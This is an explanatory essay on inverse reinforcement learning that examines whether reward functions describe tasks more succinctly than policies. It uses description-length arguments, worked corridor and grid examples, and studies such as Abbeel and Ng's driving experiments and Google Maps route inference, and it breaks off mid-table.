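# Reward functions as succinct task descriptions in inverse reinforcement learning

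## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and how descriptions are measured

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each combination of state and action, and the theory treats the agent as trying to accumulate as high a total as it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that produces a high total, usually by trial and error. Writing the reward function is trivial for chess, since a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, points out that writing one for cleaning a table is harder. Inverse reinforcement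 learning offers a way round this difficulty, because the reward function can be inferred by watching someone who does the task well.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function instead of just copying what the person does, on the premise that a reward function describes a task better than a policy does. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its distribution over actions, in each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the premise in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject.

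### Where the premise comes from

Russell had posed the problem two years before, in "Learning agents for uncertain environments". The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The premise's claim about transfer also goes back to that paper. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment, such as a little more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward function as good as it was.

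Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the premise almost word for word and described it as the presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. They did not derive it, and the closest thing to evidence they gave is a footnote on biomechanics, where researchers had found that simple hand-built reward functions often suffice to explain complicated movement. They cite, for example, the minimum-jerk principle, which explains the limb movements of primates by assuming that the animal moves as smoothly as possible. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still list the premise as the presupposition behind learning from demonstrations, but omit the word "robust".

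Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning. One was the scientific task of finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. The McGill slides give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which an engineer builds a skilled agent from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. Helicopter flight made this use famous. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight from recordings, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward function until it could perform advanced manoeuvres.

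A biologist who wants to know what a bee is trying to achieve needs the right reward function, or one close to it, while an engineer can use a wrong one as long as the helicopter flies well. The premise is easier to defend for the engineer than for the biologist, and much of the trouble with it comes from switching between the two uses.

### A corridor with five rooms

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices. For example, suppose a robot operates in a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in room 5.

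The states are the five rooms, and the actions are "left" and "right". The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here they are all 0 or 1, since each action moves the robot one room in the direction named, or leaves it in place if a wall blocks the way. Dynamics can also be noisy. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid where 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

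The robot gets a reward of 1 for each time step it spends in room 5 and 0 for every other step. The last part of the model is the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much the agent values later reward. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π for ever:

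V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Under the policy "always go right", a robot that starts in room 5 stays there and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, so room 5 has value 10. From room 4 the robot collects nothing on the first step and is then in room 5, so room 4 has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. The values for rooms 3, 2 and 1 are 8.1, 7.29 and about 6.56. Under "always go left", room 5 has value 1, because the robot collects the reward once before it leaves, and every other room has value 0.

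An optimal policy is one whose value, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Its value function V satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P stands for the dynamics. In words: the best the agent can do from here is to take the best available action now and do the best it can from wherever it lands. "Always go right" passes this test in all five rooms. In room 4, for instance, going right is worth 9, and going left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

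The reward function, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine which policies are optimal. A planner is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner returns an optimal policy, while other planners make mistakes. The planner is important to the question of succinctness because a reward function alone does not determine what the robot does.

### Running the problem backwards

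The inverse problem uses the same model without the reward function. The learner is given the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, along with either the expert's policy or a set of demonstrations, and must find a reward function that best explains what the expert did. This is essentially Arora and Doshi's definition. It leaves out Russell's variety of circumstances, since it supplies a single set of dynamics and the learner sees behaviour only in that environment.

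"Best explains" also needs a definition. The simplest is that a reward function explains a policy if the policy is optimal under it, but then the corridor has far too many solutions. A reward of 1 in room 5 makes "always go right" optimal, but so does a reward of 7 in room 5, a penalty of 1 in every other room, or a reward equal to the room's number. A reward of zero everywhere also works, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their algorithms. Later methods define "explains" differently. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), the most popular formulation is based on the principle of maximum entropy. It treats behaviour as more likely the more reward it earns, without requiring it to be optimal.

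Imitation learning starts from the same recordings but fits a policy directly to the expert's action in each recorded state, without inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng used a crude version as a baseline. It repeats the expert's action in states where it has seen the expert act, and picks an action at random in all others. If all the demonstrations in the corridor begin in room 3, this learner can only act at random in room 2. A learner that has inferred the reward "1 in room 5" can plan a route there from any room. Rawat and Rust note that economists have made the same distinction for decades. A reduced-form model summarises how people behave, while a structural model estimates the preferences behind the behaviour but has to assume that people are rational.

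The distinction is less sharp than it looks, however. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the weights. In the corridor, the features could be five indicators, one for each room. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature, or in this case the discounted time the robot spends in each room. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose μ lies within a small distance ε of the expert's. If it finds one, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's whatever the expert's real weights are, provided their length is at most 1. The algorithm guesses at reward functions along the way, but the guarantee does not depend on any guess being right, and Abbeel and Ng say that they may never recover the expert's reward function. The result is useful to an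 engineer, but it concerns matching behaviour in the environment of the demonstrations and does not support the idea that the learner has found the definition of the task.

### How to measure a description

Measuring how succinct a description is requires a unit of length and a way to write the description down. Information theory provides bits as the unit and codes as the way to write. A code assigns each object in a collection a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword, from which a decoder can recover the object. Requiring that no codeword be the beginning of another is convenient because the decoder can then tell where each one ends. An object's description length is the number of bits in its codeword.

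Codewords of this kind cannot all be short, because if their lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the codewords cannot exceed 1. A one-bit codeword contributes 1/2 to this sum, and a two-bit codeword contributes 1/4. Four objects could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for which the sum is exactly 1, so shortening one of them would require lengthening another.

Short codewords should go to common objects. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the code with the shortest average length uses about −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. An event with probability 1/2 gets one bit, and one with probability 1/8 gets three. (When −log₂ p is not a whole number, a code for long sequences can spread the fractions over many events.) Conversely, any choice of code lengths behaves like a choice of probabilities, in which an object whose codeword has ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ).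 Choosing a code for reward functions therefore means making an assumption, perhaps unintentionally, about how likely each reward function is.

Often the best way to describe data is to describe a pattern first. A two-part code states a hypothesis H and then uses it to state the data D, which takes L(H) + L(D | H) bits in total. Suppose that an observer records 100 moves of a less reliable robot, 90 to the right and 10 to the left. At one bit per move, the record takes 100 bits. Now let the hypothesis be that each move goes right with probability 0.9. Each move to the right then takes 0.15 bits and each move to the left 3.32, which comes to about 47 bits for the record. Stating the hypothesis takes another 6 to 7 bits, enough to pick out 90 from the 101 possible counts of rightward moves, so the total is roughly 54 bits. The observer could also use the whole record as the hypothesis, but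 this saves nothing, because the hypothesis would take 100 bits and the data no more. Under the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the observer chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total. Both parts must be counted, because an observer who counted only the second would always prefer to use the whole record as the hypothesis.

All of this assumes a code chosen in advance. Kolmogorov complexity is meant to avoid that choice. For a general-purpose programming language U, the Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program in U that outputs x. Any regularity in x that a program can exploit therefore lowers K_U(x). In a corridor of a million rooms, a table for the policy "always go right" takes a million bits, one per room, but a program for the same policy needs only a short loop and a number. The conditional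 version, K_U(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. It is the natural version to use here because a learner in the inverse problem is given the dynamics.

The choice of language affects description length only by a limited amount. Given two general-purpose languages U and V, a programmer can write an interpreter for V in U. If the interpreter takes c bits, then K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x, and the same argument holds in the other direction with its own constant. These constants don't depend on x, so they hardly matter when descriptions are very long. They can outweigh short descriptions, such as those in the corridor example, which take a handful of bits while an interpreter takes thousands. If one object has a shorter description than another in U, the order is certain to be the same in V only when the gap exceeds the sum of the two constants.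 This limit applies when comparing a reward function with a policy. In addition, no algorithm computes K_U(x) for every x. A short program proves that an object is simple, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists.

The length of a description can depend heavily on the language it is written in. Abbeel and Ng observe that a driver's true reward function may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness". The practical problem is to write happiness as a function of the states of the road, so that a learning algorithm can use it. The English description takes only two words because English speakers already know what happiness is. A description for a decoder without that knowledge would also have to explain happiness.

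### One sentence, two claims

The premise of 2000 contains two claims. The first is that, for the tasks that interest us, a description of the reward function takes fewer bits than a description of the policy. This claim is relative to a particular code and decoder, and the decoder must contain a planner and know the dynamics to derive behaviour from a reward. It is also unclear whether practical applications support the claim. The helicopter's reward function used 24 features, but the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, has a reward function with 360 million parameters. That does not seem succinct, although a parameter count is not a description length, and the policy for every road and destination on the map would be enormous too.

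The second claim is that a reward function inferred in one environment will transfer, producing good behaviour in another. The word "robust" belongs here too, because it also concerns what still holds when conditions change. Economists rely on this claim whenever they use a structural model to predict the effect of a new law. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where very high taxes on new cars had hardly varied, so there was no past behaviour under other rates to copy. Researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those preferences would lead to under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the estimated preferences would stay the same under the new taxes.

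A short reward function can fail to transfer to new dynamics, so length and transfer need separate tests. In the corridor, the reward functions "1 for being in room 5" and "1 for choosing the action *right*" each take a few words, and both fit the demonstrations perfectly because they make "always go right" optimal. Now suppose an electrician crosses the robot's wires, so that "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. A robot that plans afresh for the first reward changes its actions and reaches the charger, while one that plans for the second keeps choosing "right" and ends up against the wall in room 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert's behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to transfer to another, even when the two are nearly the same.

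## When a reward function is shorter than a policy

The claim about length is easiest to test on an example small enough to count every bit. Suppose a robot moves on an 8 by 8 grid with a charger in the top right corner. It can go up, down, left or right, and it stays put if the edge blocks the move. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger, which ends the task, and 0 for every other step. Because the discount factor is less than 1, the optimal policies are those that take a shortest route from every cell.

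### Counting bits on a grid

A policy written as a table has one entry for each of the 63 cells where the robot still has to move. Each entry needs two bits to pick one of four actions, so the table takes 63 × 2 = 126 bits. Writing down the reward function only requires naming the cell with the charger, which takes 6 bits because there are 64 = 2⁶ cells. By this count, the reward function is 21 times shorter than the policy.

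The two descriptions don't contain the same information, however. In the 14 cells that share a row or column with the charger, only one action lies on a shortest route, but in the other 49 cells "up" and "right" are equally good. The reward function doesn't break these ties, so 2⁴⁹ policies are optimal. An observer who wants to record which one the robot follows needs one more bit for each tie, for a total of 6 + 49 = 55 bits. The extra 49 bits matter to a biologist who is recording what an animal does, but not to an engineer who just wants the robot to reach its charger.

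Even 55 bits may be far too many, because the short rule "go right until you hit the wall, then go up" is an optimal policy and determines the robot's action in all 63 cells. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that optimal policies typically have regularities of this kind, which a program can exploit. One of their algorithms first finds every optimal action by ordinary planning, then searches the optimal action sequences for one with low estimated Kolmogorov complexity. On our grid, a robot that starts in the bottom left corner has 3,432 shortest routes, each with seven moves right and seven up. Most look like random strings, and the route that makes all seven moves right before moving up is among the simplest.

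Depending on the code, the rule can be shorter than the reward function. There are only eight rules of the form "go one way to the wall, then turn and go to the next wall", so a code reserved for them uses 3 bits, half the 6 bits needed to name the charger's cell. But a code reserved for chargers in corners would shorten the reward function to 2 bits. The 6-bit figure also depends on a specialised code, because it assumes the reader already knows that exactly one cell has a reward. If the reward function is a table with an 8-bit number for each cell, it takes 512 bits, about four times as many as the policy table.

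### What the reader needs besides the reward

The 6 bits are enough only for a reader who already has the dynamics and a planner. The dynamics of an empty grid are easy to forget because one sentence can describe them.

If the 8 by 8 grid is a maze, a wall may or may not stand on each of the 112 boundaries between neighbouring cells, so a map of the walls takes up to 112 bits. The charger still takes 6 bits to name, and the policy table still takes 126. A reader without a map would need 112 + 6 = 118 bits for the map and the charger. That leaves 8 bits for the planner before the total exceeds the length of the policy table, far too few for a route-planning program in any ordinary language. The reward function is much shorter than the policy table only for a reader who already has the planner and the dynamics.

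Kolmogorov complexity makes this general. If a planner computes the policy π from the reward function R and the dynamics P, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, then

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(P) + K(planner) + c.

The proof is a program. It contains the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the dynamics and the planner, runs the planner on the other two, and prints the resulting policy. The constant c covers the few instructions that connect the parts. If the reader already has the dynamics and the planner, the bound becomes

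K(π | P, planner) ≤ K(R | P, planner) + c.

This second inequality is a problem for the premise because "plan for this reward" is itself a description of the policy. Once the reader has a planner and a map, the reward function can't be shorter than the policy's shortest description by more than a constant. The maze's policy table may look like 126 bits of noise, but a program with the map and the planner can produce it from 6 bits and a few instructions. The comparison between 126 and 6 assumed that the reader had a planner for the reward function but not for the policy.

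Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a closely related bound while looking for a way to measure how difficult an environment is. The complexity of the simplest policy that earns the highest possible reward over t steps is at most that of the environment, including the reward function, plus K(t) and a constant. The bound has no separate term for the planner because a short program can find such a policy by exhaustive search, simulating the environment, trying the policies and keeping the best.

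There is no matching lower bound. Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that shows the agent an incompressible stream of observations and rewards it for repeating each one. The environment can be as complex as we like, but the best policy is just to copy each observation. A reward function can also be needlessly long. If our charger gives a reward with a million random decimal places, the reward function takes more than three million bits to write down, but the optimal policies don't change.

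### Paying in computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. In chess, the rules and the reward for winning have short descriptions, and so does the instruction to search every continuation to the end of the game. An optimal chess policy therefore has a short program, but nobody can run it to completion. Hernández-Orallo points out that this kind of bound on a policy's complexity no longer holds if the measure also counts running time, as Levin's Kt does by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

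Planning takes a lot of computation in less extreme cases as well. According to Rawat and Rust, one pass of the simplest planning method applies Bellman's equation once to every state and takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states. For the 8 by 8 grid that is 4 × 64² = 16,384 operations, which a computer can do quickly. But if d quantities describe a state and each has N possible values, there are N^d states, and planning soon becomes impractical as d grows.

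A short reward function replaces a long policy table with a long planning computation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the table and how often someone has to redo the planning, neither of which is a property of the task's shortest description.

### Abbeel and Ng's case for short rewards

The argument for short reward functions is good when the learner already has the dynamics and a planner. Lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method describe the policy as "typically very complex" and the reward function as "often fairly succinct". A driver's policy has to cover every arrangement of traffic, but the reward function only has to list what the driver cares about and how much, because the planner can work out when to change lanes. According to the slides, fitting a policy directly assumes that the policy is simple.

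A short reward function should also take fewer demonstrations to learn. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features in the reward function. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy appears in the formula. The guarantee is very cautious. With 64 features, a 5% chance of failure and a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest conceivable value, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations.

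Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed only a few expert demonstrations in their experiments. One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks. The reward was the same throughout each block and zero in most blocks. The policy table for this grid takes 32,768 bits, while 64 weights determine the reward function. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with two learners that compressed the policy in the same way, storing one rule for each block. One learner always took the expert's most common action in the block, and the other chose actions at random, each as often as the expert took it there. Neither matched the expert, however many demonstrations it was given, because one rule per block is too coarse to represent the optimal policy.

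This is good evidence that 64 numbers can describe a task better as a reward function than as a policy. But Abbeel and Ng generated the rewards block by block, so their encoding of reward functions fitted this world exactly, and there was no reason to expect their encoding of policies to do the same.

Their better-known experiment was a simulation of motorway driving. The car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and has five actions: steer into one of three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or right. Five of the reward function's 15 features indicate the car's lane or side of the road, and the other ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while in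 the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style, and a person then looked at the resulting policies and chose one.

Abbeel and Ng report that, judged qualitatively, the algorithm reproduced every driving style. The nice driver and its imitator both spent about 60% of the time in the right lane. The match was looser for the nasty driver, who spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while its imitator spent 32%. The reward weights mostly make sense. For example, collisions have a weight of −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. However, the experiment had no true reward function to compare the weights with.

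By a rough calculation, the reward function might be about a hundredth as long as the policy. At 8 bits per weight, its 15 weights take 120 bits. If the state records the car's own position and which of the same ten distances the nearest car in each of the three lanes is at, there are 5 × 10³ = 5,000 states. A policy table that lists one of five actions for each state takes about 11,600 bits.

The 120 bits don't include the features, which Abbeel and Ng chose by hand, deciding that lanes and collisions matter to a driver and the colour of the other cars does not. The list of features is in effect a code for reward functions, in which "stay right and don't crash" has a short codeword and "follow red cars" has none. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that a separate feature for every combination of state and action would allow any reward function, but with 5,000 states and five actions that means 25,000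 weights, which makes the reward function longer than the policy table. They leave the automatic construction of features as an open problem, so the experiment shows that a reward function is short once a person has chosen the right features.

### Policies that fit in a few numbers

A good vocabulary can shorten policies too. In many operations research problems, the best action changes only at certain thresholds. Suppose a shop can hold 1,000 units of a product and its manager decides each evening how many to order. Under standard assumptions about costs, the optimal policy has the form "if stock is below s, order enough to bring it up to S". Two 10-bit numbers specify this policy, while a table with an order for every stock level would take about 10,000 bits. The reward function consists of five numbers: the selling price, the purchase price, the fixed cost of an order, the cost of storage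 and the cost of turning a customer away. At 10 bits each, they take 50 bits, compared with 20 for the policy.

In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) develops this into a general theory. A policy divides the states into regions and assigns one action to each, so the boundaries and actions are enough to reconstruct it. For policies that are regular enough, the length of this description depends on the shape of the boundaries and hardly at all on the number of states. Earlier researchers had proved that optimal policies have this structure in areas such as inventory control, queueing and resource allocation. The theory does not apply to an irregular maze, where the best action can change from one cell to the next.

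In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) tested whether a learner does better by estimating a reward function or by copying the expert's actions directly. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. For each problem, they chose a reward function, computed an optimal policy to serve as the expert, and recorded 50 to 500 steps of its behavior. A classifier learned the expert's actions directly, while two inverse reinforcement learning methods inferred a reward function, from which a planner computed a policy. They scored each method by the fraction of the expert's value that its policy lost.

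Their theoretical analysis favoured the classifier, because the guarantee for one of the reward methods contains an extra term for errors in estimating the features of the expert's future path. I would not put much weight on this, since the guarantees are loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed bound on the classifier's loss exceeds the largest possible loss unless the classifier errs less than 1% of the time.

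The experimental results were more mixed and depended on the expert's reward function. When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, the classifier did better as the recordings grew longer. When at most one combination in fifty had a reward, the reward methods improved and the classifier got slightly worse. When the reward depended only on the state, the reward methods beat the classifier.

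Length explains part of this pattern. A separate reward for every combination of state and action takes between 250 and 1,000 random numbers, while the policy table has at most 100 entries, so the classifier did better where the policy was the shorter description. But length doesn't explain why the reward methods did best when the reward depended only on the state, since those rewards take 50 to 100 numbers and the sparse reward functions had at most 20. Piot and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how far ahead the expert has to look. A wrong action loses little reward if every action brings its own, but it can lose a lot if the reward depends on where the agent ends up.

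They also changed the transition probabilities after the demonstrations, but not which next states were possible. With enough data and a reward that was sparse or depended only on the state, the reward methods did better in the changed problem than the expert's original policy, which a perfect copy could only match. With dense random rewards, the classifier still did better. The planner had the complete dynamics in all of these tests and the classifier did not, so the reward methods succeeded partly because of that extra knowledge.

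### Three hundred and sixty million parameters

Google Maps is the hardest case for anyone who expects reward functions to be short. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats road segments as states and turns as actions, which gives 200 million states. It compares three reward functions, which are a weighted sum of road features such as travel time, distance and surface, a neural network, and a function with a separate parameter for every connection in the road network. The table gives the results for driving in nine test cities with the paper's best training method, and the parameter counts for the worldwide versions.

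| Reward function | Parameters | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties (baseline) | not learned | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One parameter per connection | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per connection | about 360 million | 50.3% |

The weighted sum achieves more than a third of the total improvement with about 1/90,000 of the parameters. Worldwide, the largest model matched 15.9% more driving routes than the baseline. The paper's headline figure of 16–24% "at a global scale" is slightly overstated, because the upper end comes from mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which there was no global data.

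Many of the extra parameters may have little to do with what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The large model learned a high reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. That parameter lengthens the reward function only because the map was wrong. The training method also pushes the separate parameters towards zero, and a sensible code would use very few bits for the zeros, so the description may be much shorter than 360 million numbers.

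Even at full length, the reward function is far smaller than a policy table. Each destination has its own optimal policy, but all destinations can share one reward function, with only a fixed adjustment at the destination. Barnes and colleagues note that, for S states and A actions, a reward table grows in proportion to SA, while a policy table that covers every destination grows in proportion to S²A. With 200 million states, S² is 4 × 10¹⁶. On our 8 by 8 grid, policy tables for all 64 possible chargers would take 64 × 126 = 8,064 bits.

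The bound still applies, so a program that contains the reward function, the map and a planner is also a short description of all these policies. Google's system is close to this. It computes the reward for every connection in advance, stores the results in a database, and searches for the best path when a request comes in. Barnes and colleagues rejected a learned policy mainly because they thought evaluating it at every step of every route would be too slow for a live service.

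## Why the zero reward makes every behaviour optimal

A short reward function describes a task only if it fits the behaviour, and the simplest test of fit is whether it makes the behaviour optimal. The shortest reward function, zero in every state, passes this test for every policy in every environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising all the reward functions that pass for a given policy, and the resulting formula shows why zero is always one of them.

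### The condition for optimality

Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a vector with one number per state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that taking a in state s leads to state s′. For a policy π, let P_π be the matrix whose row for each state s is copied from P_a, where a is the action π takes in s.

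The value of the policy is the present reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted time that the agent spends in s′ if it starts in s, so the formula multiplies the time spent in each state by the reward there and adds up the results.

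According to Bellman's equation, π is optimal if no other action would do better in any state. The agent gets the present state's reward whatever it does, so only the value of the next state matters. The policy's action must lead to at least as much value, on average, as any other action: P_πV ≥ P_aV. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every action a.

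Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves this in a few lines. The condition is both necessary and sufficient as long as γ is above 0. (If γ is 0, the agent ignores the future, and every policy is optimal under a reward that depends only on the state.)

For example, consider a corridor with only two rooms, where the charger is in room 2, γ = 0.9, and the policy is "always go right". A robot that starts in room 1 spends one step there and then a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 steps in room 2, so V(1) = R(1) + 9R(2). A robot that starts in room 2 stays there, so V(2) = 10R(2). From either room, "right" leads to room 2 and "left" leads to room 1, so the optimality condition in both rooms is V(2) ≥ V(1), which simplifies to R(2) ≥ R(1).

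The charger's reward, R(1) = 0 and R(2) = 1, satisfies the condition. So does R(1) = R(2) = 0, because 0 ≥ 0, and so does any other constant reward. In general, a constant reward c gives every state the value c/(1 − γ), so the agent has no reason to prefer one next state to another. For the policy "always go left", the condition is R(1) ≥ R(2), and only constant rewards satisfy both conditions.

A nonzero constant reward makes every behaviour optimal only if the task never ends. If the task ends when the robot reaches the charger, a reward of −1 for every step makes the shortest route optimal, because the robot stops receiving negative rewards once it arrives. The zero reward makes every behaviour optimal whether or not the task ends.

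If a reward function satisfies the condition, so does a tenth or a millionth of it, so some solutions are arbitrarily close to zero. A learner that excludes only the zero reward could therefore still return a reward of 0.000001 in room 1 and 0.0000011 in room 2.

Some policies are optimal only if the reward is constant. One example is the policy of a robot that stays where it is by going left against the wall in room 1 and right against the wall in room 2. This policy is optimal only if V(1) ≥ V(2) and V(2) ≥ V(1), so the two rewards must be equal. The same is true of a robot that changes rooms at every step. A state reward can therefore explain two of the four deterministic policies in this corridor only as indifference, although the first robot may well dislike moving. To express that dislike, the reward has to depend on the action.

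### A reward that copies the policy

If the reward can depend on the action, then for every deterministic policy π there is a reward that makes π the only optimal policy. This policy-copying reward is 1 if the agent takes the action that π takes in its current state, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can get more. An agent that departs from π loses 1 at that step and can never make up the loss. This holds for any dynamics and any state the agent can start from.

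The zero reward explains both the robot that stays put and the robot that keeps changing rooms. It also explains a robot on the 8 by 8 grid whose builder chose the action for each cell by tossing two coins. The claim that a robot maximises some reward function therefore doesn't rule out any deterministic policy.

The policy-copying reward is also useless as a summary. For the 8 by 8 grid, it takes the same 126 bits as the policy table, plus a short rule that gives a reward of 1 for a match. A better encoding doesn't help, because short programs can convert the policy into its copying reward and back, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a constant. The copying reward also doesn't need a planner that looks ahead, since the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward.

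Rescaling a reward function is harmless, unlike replacing it with either of these degenerate rewards. Multiplying the function by 7 multiplies the value of every policy by 7, so their ranking stays the same. Potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A biologist who has found an animal's reward function up to changes like these has learned what the animal prefers in that environment. Finding the zero reward would teach the biologist nothing, and the copying reward would only repeat the observations.

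### What optimality leaves out

A reward function meets the optimality condition if it makes the observed behaviour optimal, no matter how much other behaviour it also makes optimal. On the 8 by 8 grid, there are 4⁶³ = 2¹²⁶ deterministic policies. The charger's reward makes 2⁴⁹ of them optimal, or one in 2⁷⁷. The zero reward makes all of them optimal, and the copying reward makes only one optimal. If the robot follows a shortest route to the charger from every cell, all three reward functions meet the condition.

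The zero reward makes every behaviour optimal because every behaviour earns the same total, zero. It therefore fits any observed behaviour, just as a forecast that it will either rain or not fits any weather. The usual way to deal with such forecasts is to give credit for ruling out things that don't happen, but exact optimality gives no such credit. The zero reward is also the shortest reward function in any sensible code, so a search for the most succinct reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal will always return it.

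### Ng and Russell's repair

Ng and Russell kept the optimality condition and added what they called natural heuristics for choosing among the solutions. They gave a separate algorithm for each of three cases: a table of rewards over finitely many states, a weighted sum of features over a possibly infinite number of states, and an expert known only from recorded trajectories. The first is the easiest to follow. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* and implement it in about thirty lines of code.

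The first step is to prefer reward functions under which the expert's action is clearly the best. In each state, the margin is the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus the expected value under the next best action. The learner looks for the reward function with the largest total margin over all states. The zero reward has a margin of 0 in every state, so its total is smaller than that of any reward function that gives the expert's action a positive margin somewhere.

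This step has no solution on its own, because doubling the reward function doubles the margin. The learner therefore limits every reward to between −R_max and R_max, where R_max is any positive number and affects only the scale of the answer.

The learner then subtracts a penalty of λ times the total absolute size of the rewards, |R(1)| + |R(2)| + …. The Gradient describes this as encouraging the rewards to be non-zero in only a few states. The complete problem is to maximise

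total margin − λ · Σ |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and the bound.

This is almost a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. The margin and the absolute values aren't linear, but each can be rewritten in linear form with a simple trick. For the margin, the learner adds one unknown per state and requires it to be no larger than the expert's lead over each other action. Maximising then raises this unknown until it equals the smallest lead.

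The corridor with five rooms is small enough to solve by hand. For the policy "always go right", with γ = 0.9, most terms of the total margin cancel, which leaves 2V(5) − 2V(1). In terms of the rewards, this is

6.88 R(5) − 1.46 R(4) − 1.62 R(3) − 1.80 R(2) − 2 R(1).

One unit of reward in room 5 therefore adds 6.88 to the margin, and one unit of punishment in room 1 adds 2. The objective subtracts λ for each unit, so the learner gives a room a non-zero reward only if the gain per unit is larger than λ. With R_max = 1, the solutions are as follows.

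| Penalty λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.46 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.46 to 1.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
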